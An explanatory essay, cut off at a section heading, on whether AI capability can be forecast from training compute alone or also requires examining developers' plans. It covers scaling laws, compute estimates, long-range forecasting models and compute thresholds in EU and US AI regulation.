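# Can future AI capability be inferred from compute and tools alone, or must planned uses be examined?

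## What is being inferred, and from what

Compute means processing capacity, either the specialised chips a developer has or the arithmetic operations those chips perform. Building and running a large AI system takes a great deal of it, and outsiders can often estimate how much a company has from its power supply, financial filings and data centre size, well before its next system exists. People forecasting AI capability therefore tend to start from compute, together with the developer's data and software tools. The objection is that two developers can use the same chips very differently, so nobody can predict the result without also examining what the developer plans to do. How much that objection matters depends largely on who is asking and how far ahead they need the answer.

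Forecasters look years ahead and usually settle for the right order of magnitude. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the size of future training runs from electricity supply. Companies had already discussed building data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the paper found that these would support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario of rapid AI progress, combines 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI compute with 1.5-fold annual growth in the leading company's share of it. This gives about a 40-fold increase in that company's compute by December 2027. Both results are amounts of computation, and a forecaster must still infer from them what systems will be able to do. AI 2027 also separately projects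 how leading companies will divide their compute.

Regulators have a shorter horizon, from a few weeks to about a year, and mainly need to know before release which models deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations of training compute. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's training compute before the first large training run starts, since they allocate the compute for that run in advance.

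It is less clear how much a developer can know by then. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, lists what a developer typically knows at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has an approximate model size and a ceiling on available compute, with very high uncertainty. It has a final configuration and committed hardware only in the last two weeks or so. A regulator who waits for firm numbers gets days of warning before the run, plus the months the run takes.

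Evaluators need more specific information: which abilities to test for, with what tools, and when the system will be ready. They need it weeks in advance. If an authority needs four weeks to set up its testing infrastructure and assign experts, as in an example from Erben and colleagues, it must be notified at least four weeks before the model is complete. A large compute figure is a reason to book experts, but it is of little help in deciding whether they should be chemists or network engineers.

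### From chips to capability

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each one is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

Analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, so a chip with twice the H100's rate counts as two. This measure leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter for running finished models. Epoch AI has a separate index that includes them.

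A developer first uses its chips for experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes companies that run trials at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material written by other models) and train models that they never release. What staff learn from this work shapes the later training run, but official counts can leave out the compute it used. The European Commission, for example, does not ask developers to include compute that helps a model only through lessons learnt by people.

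The first large training run, called pre-training, then builds a model's general abilities from a very large body of data. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error. Runs for the most advanced systems usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues.

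Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn rewards more likely. An answer might earn a reward because a person approves of it or because it is correct. These methods can improve particular skills a lot with comparatively little compute.

After that, the developer runs the model for users or its own staff, a stage called inference. How well the model does depends partly on how much computation the developer allows per task. The developer may also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a programming environment, a company's files, or laboratory equipment. The capability that matters to all three askers is what a system can do when someone sets it a task with a stated budget and stated tools. That depends on several decisions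 that a figure for chips doesn't capture.

### Whose capability, and which plans

An inference about future capability can be about an actor (a company or a state) or about a particular system, and the compute figure means something different in each case. For an existing system, training compute measures the training already done. It doesn't tell us how much more training the system will get, or how much compute and which tools people will use to run it. A company has yet to use much of its compute, and some of it will go to models that nobody has designed yet. The company's current capability may also be well ahead of its latest release.

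Even an actor's holdings are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, including about 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from cloud companies. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million because Epoch is unsure how Google divides its large fleet among DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI work. Forecasters count holdings to avoid guessing about plans, but the count already includes a guess about allocation. The problem is worse when the actor is a state, since the chips within its borders belong to many firms with no common plan.

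"Planned use" is also loose, and people who argue about it may have any of three things in mind.

Allocation is how a developer divides its compute among experiments, final training runs, customers, safety work and idle capacity. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development, and that research and development had a larger share in 2024.

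The design of a training run covers the model's size, the data and the skills that the developer trains for. An example from the European Commission shows how much these choices can matter. A developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model of weather patterns, ten times the amount the Commission treats as one sign of a general-purpose model, but the model cannot write or speak and does not count as general-purpose.

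End use is what the holder wants the result for, such as a product to sell, a research assistant for its own staff, or a means of breaking into computer networks. It affects capability less directly, through the skills the developer chooses to train and the tools and budget it supplies later. It is probably also the hardest of the three to infer from hardware, because the same model on the same chips can serve legitimate or criminal purposes.

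Evidence that one kind of plan matters does not show whether the others do. A forecaster can be right that allocation matters a great deal and still have no reason to consider end use, but end use may be the main concern for someone preparing tests of dangerous abilities. European practice already considers both holdings and plans. When a developer argues that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, the European Commission strongly advises the developer to describe the model's expected tool use, as well as its number of parameters and training techniques.

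### From holdings to a training run

The usual way to turn a stock of chips into the size of a training run is a multiplication:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the FLOP per second that a chip could perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that training achieves. It falls well short of 100% because data takes time to move through memory and some calculations must wait for others to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs.

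Take 100,000 H100s, the number that Elon Musk's company xAI had installed at its Memphis site by July 2024. At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, 35% utilisation and 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the sum is:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about thirteen times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

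The peak speed needs some care. NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, twice the figure above, with an asterisk. A footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet explains that the number assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip saves work by skipping zeros, and that the speed without it is half as high. Anyone who copies the headline number into the formula doubles the answer. The other inputs move it too, as the same 100,000 chips show under different assumptions:

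| Assumption | Training run |
|---|---|
| 35% utilisation, 90 days | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 35% utilisation, 90 days, headline speed used by mistake | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20% utilisation, 60 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60% utilisation, 120 days | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10% utilisation, 90 days | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

A forecaster who only needs the right order of magnitude can tolerate the sixfold spread between the 60-day and 120-day cases, but it is more of a problem for a regulator enforcing a fixed threshold. The last row also matters because utilisation depends partly on what the developer chooses to run, so it cannot be inferred from the hardware alone. Denain and Wu assume clearly lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

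The largest assumption, in the first term, is that every chip works on the same run for the whole period. The multiplication is valid only if this holds, and the European Commission attaches the same condition to its version of the formula. If the number of chips changes during training, developers are to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

For a past run, this is simple accounting. Epoch AI took OpenAI's report that its ImageGPT model had needed about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, assumed 30% utilisation, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For a future run, the number of chips depends on how many the developer decides to assign to it. If the whole stock of chips is used in the formula instead, the result is a ceiling, the largest run that those chips could complete in the time. The same cluster could instead produce a dozen models of GPT-4's size,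 or spend the quarter serving customers. The actual run can therefore be much smaller than the ceiling. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, though spending is an imperfect guide to the number of operations, since experiments tend to use their chips less efficiently.

A second formula reaches the same quantity from the design of the run:

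FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. By this formula, 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP could train a model of one trillion parameters on 45 trillion tokens, or one half that size on 90 trillion, and the chip count does not determine which. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two when an analyst has the inputs for both. Before training starts, an outsider may be able to estimate the hardware, but companies usually keep the planned size of the model and its data private.

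### Where the positions part

One view is that compute and its growth rate predict capability well enough that forecasters do not need to know any particular developer's plans. A second is that compute helps identify which models deserve attention, but testing the systems themselves is necessary to establish what they can do. A third is that the amount of compute an actor holds sets little more than an upper limit on capability, so forecasters must also consider how the actor will divide its compute, what it will train, and what it wants the result for.

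The two positions differ on four questions. The first is how closely training compute determines what a model can do, and the second is how much post-training, inference budgets and tools add afterwards. The third is how much the division of compute affects what a developer builds next. The fourth is whether outsiders can learn a developer's plans and trust what they learn.

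## The case for forecasting capability from compute

Forecasters who rely on compute accept that some companies use their chips better than others, but they think these differences are small compared with the growth in compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts that growth at about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 for notable frontier training runs, which compounds to more than a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, a company that wastes half its compute is only about five and a half months behind one that wastes none. The argument only works if capability depends on compute in a regular way, and the best evidence that it does comes from scaling laws.

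### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. Researchers obtain one by fitting a curve to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

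L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures the model's average error in predicting the next token. It falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

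The published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper by reading each dot's position and colour, then refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
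| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

Part of the discrepancy came from rounding β, and the rest from fitting software that stopped before finding the best values, which the original team confirmed. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model the size of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. They had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, in line with their other two methods.

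With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.974. Ten times the compute, split so that parameters and tokens each grow about 3.2-fold, lowers it to about 1.921. The part of the loss that training can remove falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so the returns diminish at a predictable rate.

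Other groups have found similar regularities. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and confirmed its advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and reports that in nearly all studies, loss falls as roughly the −0.05 power of compute when the fitted curve omits the floor E. Each tenfold increase in compute then reduces loss by about 11%. A curve with no floor eventually predicts loss close to zero, so it can't hold indefinitely.

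The exact shape of the curve relating loss to compute is still in dispute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an amended formula and compares it with the Chinchilla form on runs far outside the fitted range. The amended formula's error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla form's in one test and nearly equal to it in another. A forecaster can be fairly confident that loss will keep falling smoothly with compute, but less confident of what the loss will be after compute grows by several more orders of magnitude.

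### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

However, loss doesn't directly measure capability. We can't tell from a loss of 1.92 whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt to predict both loss and capability for a real system.

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI's staff trained smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They fitted a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss, C is training compute and c is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, and extended it to GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results. It closely matched GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

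OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of short Python programming tasks, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group that the GPT-4 Technical Report shows in detail and almost as good for the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Because the method extrapolates from smaller models' success rates, it works only on problems that those models solve at least occasionally and can't predict an ability they lack altogether.

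Some trends also change direction. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI's successful forecast for GPT-4 is good evidence that compute predicts loss, and some abilities, once the training method is fixed. But OpenAI knew the method because it had designed the run. It published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, and an outsider with only an estimate of OpenAI's chips could not have made the same forecast.

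### From a compute requirement to a date

Long-range forecasts usually start with an estimate of the compute needed to train a system with a given ability using current methods. The forecaster then projects how much compute a developer will be able to afford each year, based on spending and chip prices, and multiplies it by a factor for improved methods. The product, called effective compute, is the amount of compute that current methods would need to get the same result. The forecast date is the year when effective compute passes the estimated requirement.

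Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, applied this procedure to transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress. To estimate the requirement, she compared AI training with processes in biology. Her main estimates multiply three quantities:

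training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the processing a model would do in one second if it worked at human speed. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the human brain. She used the usual ratio of computation to parameters to infer that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and a scaling law to infer how many examples it would need for training. The length of an example depends on how long the model must work before training can tell whether it did well. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on the length, the median training requirement ranges from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, took about 10^23 FLOP to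 train.

She combined these estimates with three others. One is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another is the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. The third is based on a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The weighted result had a median date in the early 2050s.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI systems would speed up the research that produces better AI. Faster research increases effective compute, which makes the next systems more capable and speeds up research again. Cotra's calculation lacked this loop. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

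Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, replaces the comparison with brains by a scaling law. It imagines a judge reading a text and trying to decide whether a model or a human expert wrote it. The closer the model's loss is to the floor E, the more text the judge must read to be sure. If the judge still can't tell after a whole scientific paper, the model can presumably produce work of that kind. For a judge who wants given odds of being right, the relationship is roughly:

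tokens needed ≈ slowdown × ln(odds) / (L − E)

The slowdown accounts for people detecting differences less efficiently than an ideal statistical judge. In a poll of Epoch AI's staff, the median guess was a factor of 53.

This method is very sensitive to the fitted constants. Suppose the judge wants odds of 100 to 1 and a paper runs to 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for a typical one. The model's loss must be within about 0.044 of the floor. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, and the best division between parameters and data, reaching that loss takes about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. With the corrected constants it takes about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the compute of the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s calculated earlier. The fiftyfold difference comes entirely from two fits to much the same experiments. Epoch AI's default settings used the original exponents.

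Under those settings, the Direct Approach gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI presented this as an illustration of what current trends would imply, not as its authors' overall view. One limitation is that the scaling law came from internet text and might not apply to scientific writing.

### The objection from unknown methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about advanced AI, criticized Cotra's approach in 2021. He argued that the compute a system needs depends on how people build it, and nobody yet knew how to build the kind of system she was forecasting. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected a change of method too fundamental to express as a multiplier on existing algorithms. Similarly, people could build aeroplanes by 1920 but not in 1900, and the reason wasn't that engineers had become some number of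 times better at what they were doing in 1900.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, argues that averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of something the forecaster understands, but not when the estimates have no connection to the quantity being forecast. Its example is the evolutionary estimate, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. It is hard to see how their nervous systems could help estimate the compute needed to train an AI system.

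Epoch AI built a partial answer into the Direct Approach. Developers will adopt a new method only if it works better than the known one, so new methods can only lower the compute requirement. Epoch AI therefore treated its estimate as a soft upper bound and shifted its distribution towards lower values. This reasoning holds only if the known method would eventually reach the goal. It also gives a latest plausible date, which helps little if the concern is how soon the system might arrive.

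The forecasts' record partly supports both sides. Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. But they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on that part of the model. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. Cotra had assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now common among forecasters.

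So the forecast failed in its treatment of methods, which is where Yudkowsky said it was weakest. But correcting one growth rate repaired most of the error, which would be surprising if progress in methods were as unmeasurable as he claimed. Alexander also notes that, as of early 2026, scaling laws had mostly held and nothing had replaced deep learning.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that last point. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times its predecessor's. It attributes much of the recent progress to models that compute for longer before they answer. Alexander agrees that this visibly changed the trend around 2024, but thinks the change was too small to matter for a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. He is probably right about a forecast to 2050, but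 someone forecasting two years ahead in 2023 would have missed most of what changed.

### Task length and compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most explicit recent version of the compute view. It forecasts a measured quantity, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, and so avoids having to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

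Their model has two parts. The time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by a factor M for the quality of algorithms:

H = F(M × C)

The algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute of their own, X:

dM/dt ∝ M^(1−b) × X^λ

Here λ measures how much progress speeds up when experiment compute increases, and b measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the algorithms get better.

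The second equation makes the growth rate of M proportional to X^λ / M^b. For that rate to be steady, M^b has to grow as fast as X^λ, so M grows at λ/b times the rate of X. If experiment compute grows quickly, M approaches this path within months. Let g stand for a growth rate and ε for the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the algorithms unchanged. The first equation then gives:

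g_H = ε × (g_C + (λ/b) × g_X)

Whitfill and colleagues further assume that training and experiments take constant shares of total research compute, R. The two growth rates are then both equal to g_R, and the result is a simple proportion:

g_H = ε × (1 + λ/b) × g_R

Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

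The team tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If ε is constant, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's training balanced size and data. The estimated ε was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon nearly three times as long.

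The evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two model families, most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. Other theories would also predict a constant slope.

They then replaced the historical growth rate with OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press. In that projection, growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Systems that complete one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because time horizons at 80% reliability start shorter, so more of their growth comes after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow. For example, systems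 that complete one-week tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The model assumes that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. This rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. Under this assumption, even millions of AI researchers would make no difference if they had to share the same chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, and halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That version still assumes that research staff keep growing at their past rate. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast stops being valid if AI systems become a large and fast-growing research workforce.

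The 2024 kink in time horizons that Alexander describes is a more immediate difficulty, because the proportionality depends on steady growth throughout the period. If time horizons began to lengthen faster without a matching rise in compute growth, the ratio between the two growth rates changed, and a forecast fitted to the whole period averages the ratios from before and after the change.

### Why plans might add little

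A forecaster can use this model without knowing what any developer intends to do, provided that differences between plans are small or cancel out.

There is some reason to expect only small differences in how efficiently developers use compute. Competing developers read the same research, buy similar chips and soon copy what works. Of the five very large language models that Hoffmann and colleagues list from before Chinchilla, three were trained on 300 billion tokens and a fourth on 270 billion, although the models came from different companies and ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters. Developers were following an influential earlier scaling law that recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. The advice was poor, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Chinchilla's ratio of data to model size reduced the compute needed by a factor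 of only 1.75 to 4. When training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the larger saving is equivalent to about eleven months of growth.

When developers' plans differ, the differences may average out. Suppose five developers have equal compute, and each one's choices independently make that compute about three times more or less effective than expected. The typical error for the group's average is then only about 1.6-fold. The frontier depends on the best developer instead of the average one, so it varies more, by about twofold under the same assumptions. It is still easier to predict than any one developer's results, because when one developer makes a poor choice, another has usually made a better one.

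These two arguments weaken each other, however. Errors cancel only if developers make them independently, but developers who copy one another tend to make the same mistakes and abandon them at the same time. Before Chinchilla, almost the whole industry was training models that were too large for their data. Errors are also less likely to cancel when a few companies control much of the compute. AI 2027 projects that by the end of 2027 the two or three largest users will each control 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute, so a single company's decision could move the frontier noticeably.

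A further argument is that money spent on compute also pays for better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. If so, a forecaster who counts all research compute has already counted much of the cause of algorithmic progress, even without knowing which ideas will succeed. Whitfill and colleagues also find that the division of compute between training and experiments can be ignored if both grow at the same rate, or if their shares are in proportion to their returns. They consider both conditions plausible, but their own numbers count against the second. They assume elsewhere that training takes a tenth of research compute, but they also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b, and at that value the shares would be in proportion only if training took about half. The model therefore depends on training and experiments growing at the same rate, which is a reasonable assumption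 for an industry over several years but a riskier one for a company that has just changed its strategy.

### The industry's frontier and one developer's next model

The case for forecasting from compute is strongest for the industry as a whole. The global chip stock changes slowly, since factories and data centres take time to build, and forecasters can check their estimates of it against production and sales. AI 2027 reflects this by describing its forecasts of how many chips there will be and who will hold them as relatively informed, and its forecasts of how companies will use the chips as far more conditional on its scenario.

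Forecasts of the industry's best benchmark scores have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median prediction was about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the forecasters' comments, Epoch AI suspects that many of them did not extend the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores. If so, guessing at companies' intentions made the Cybench forecasts less accurate.

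The most prominent recent claim that a system was on trend also concerns cybersecurity. In 2026, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the model "right about on trend" for its size and training compute. He added that people had been forecasting such hacking abilities for years. He may well be right, but he gives no figures for the model's size or compute and doesn't say which trend he means. A model can also be on trend in general ability but well above trend in one skill, such as hacking.

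For a single developer, the forecast also requires the developer's share of the world's chips, the fraction that will go to training, and some idea of the training method. OpenAI had all of this for GPT-4. Whitfill and colleagues had less, and took their most important input, the future growth of compute, from OpenAI's spending projection, which is a plan that OpenAI can change.

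## The case for using compute as a filter and tests as the verdict

Regulators can choose which models to examine without forecasting what each one will be able to do. A rough link between compute and capability may be enough for that choice, because the examination corrects many of the mistakes in selection.

Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend this use of compute in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. The paper is separate from the Commission study with a similar title. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds to decide which models to look at, and only rarely to decide what safety measures a developer must take.

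### Six reasons to start with compute

The most important reason to use compute as a filter is that it correlates with risk. Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws, which link more compute to lower loss. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when misused. They also tend to have more users, who depend on them more heavily, so their failures affect more people. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the link between compute and risk is perhaps the most controversial part of their case.

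Compute is also easy to quantify, because a developer can calculate it as a single number, at little cost, from the design of the run or from hardware records. Outsiders' estimates carry the sixfold uncertainty shown earlier, but the developer is normally the one required to count. Benchmarks are less durable than compute, since a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may not do so next year.

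Regulators can have at least an estimate of a model's training compute before training starts, so a rule based on compute can apply during training, for example by requiring strong protection against theft. Test results and user numbers come too late to trigger such a rule.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's architecture or training data. This helps less with a company like Google, which owns its chips, because no independent supplier can confirm its usage.

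Compute thresholds are fairly hard to evade. With the same methods, a smaller training run produces a weaker model, so a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold also reduces the risk. It would be easier to make a model do badly on a particular test. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator, because either way a more capable model falls below the threshold.

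Finally, filtering by compute spares small developers, because compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At the same price and 35% utilisation, the formula used earlier gives about $14 million for the smaller run. Most academic groups can't afford either run, but a well-funded startup can, and the cost falls as chips improve.

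Heim and Koessler point out that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8, and compute had no other connection with risk, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. Harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" and that regulators should use it to trigger relatively light duties, such as notification and testing. Developers should be able to drop precautions that the tests show to be unnecessary. Rules on matters such as copyright or discrimination in hiring shouldn't depend on compute.

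Regulators in other fields already work this way. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a fuller study.

### How the European presumption works

The EU's AI Act fits this pattern fairly well. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

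The developer can contest the presumption under Article 52 by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments that aren't well enough substantiated. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the evidence can include benchmark results and scaling laws, and the developer's duties continue during the review. A developer might use a scaling law to show that its model, although large, should perform well below the leading systems.

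The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, data, capabilities and number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons. So the threshold mainly determines who has to make the case, which is the developer for models above it and the Commission for models below it.

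The European Commission treats its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in much the same way. A model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Narrow models are excluded, as in the weather example, while a model below the threshold still qualifies if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy even for generality and says it may use benchmarks in future.

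EU legislators amended many parts of the AI Act in 2026 but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, as the copy of the amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That regulation took effect on 27 July, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering safety, security and independent evaluations of models. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself, so the law now has a working second stage in addition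 to its compute filter.

### The American line at 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government about models above it and share their safety test results. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

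California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish certain information when they release such a model and must report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same compute threshold.

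California has no equivalent of the European rebuttal, so a model above the compute threshold is covered whatever the tests show. This is easier to defend because most of the duties concern disclosure, and Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger light requirements. The bigger gap is that California has no procedure for designating a dangerous model that used less compute.

### How many models the lines capture

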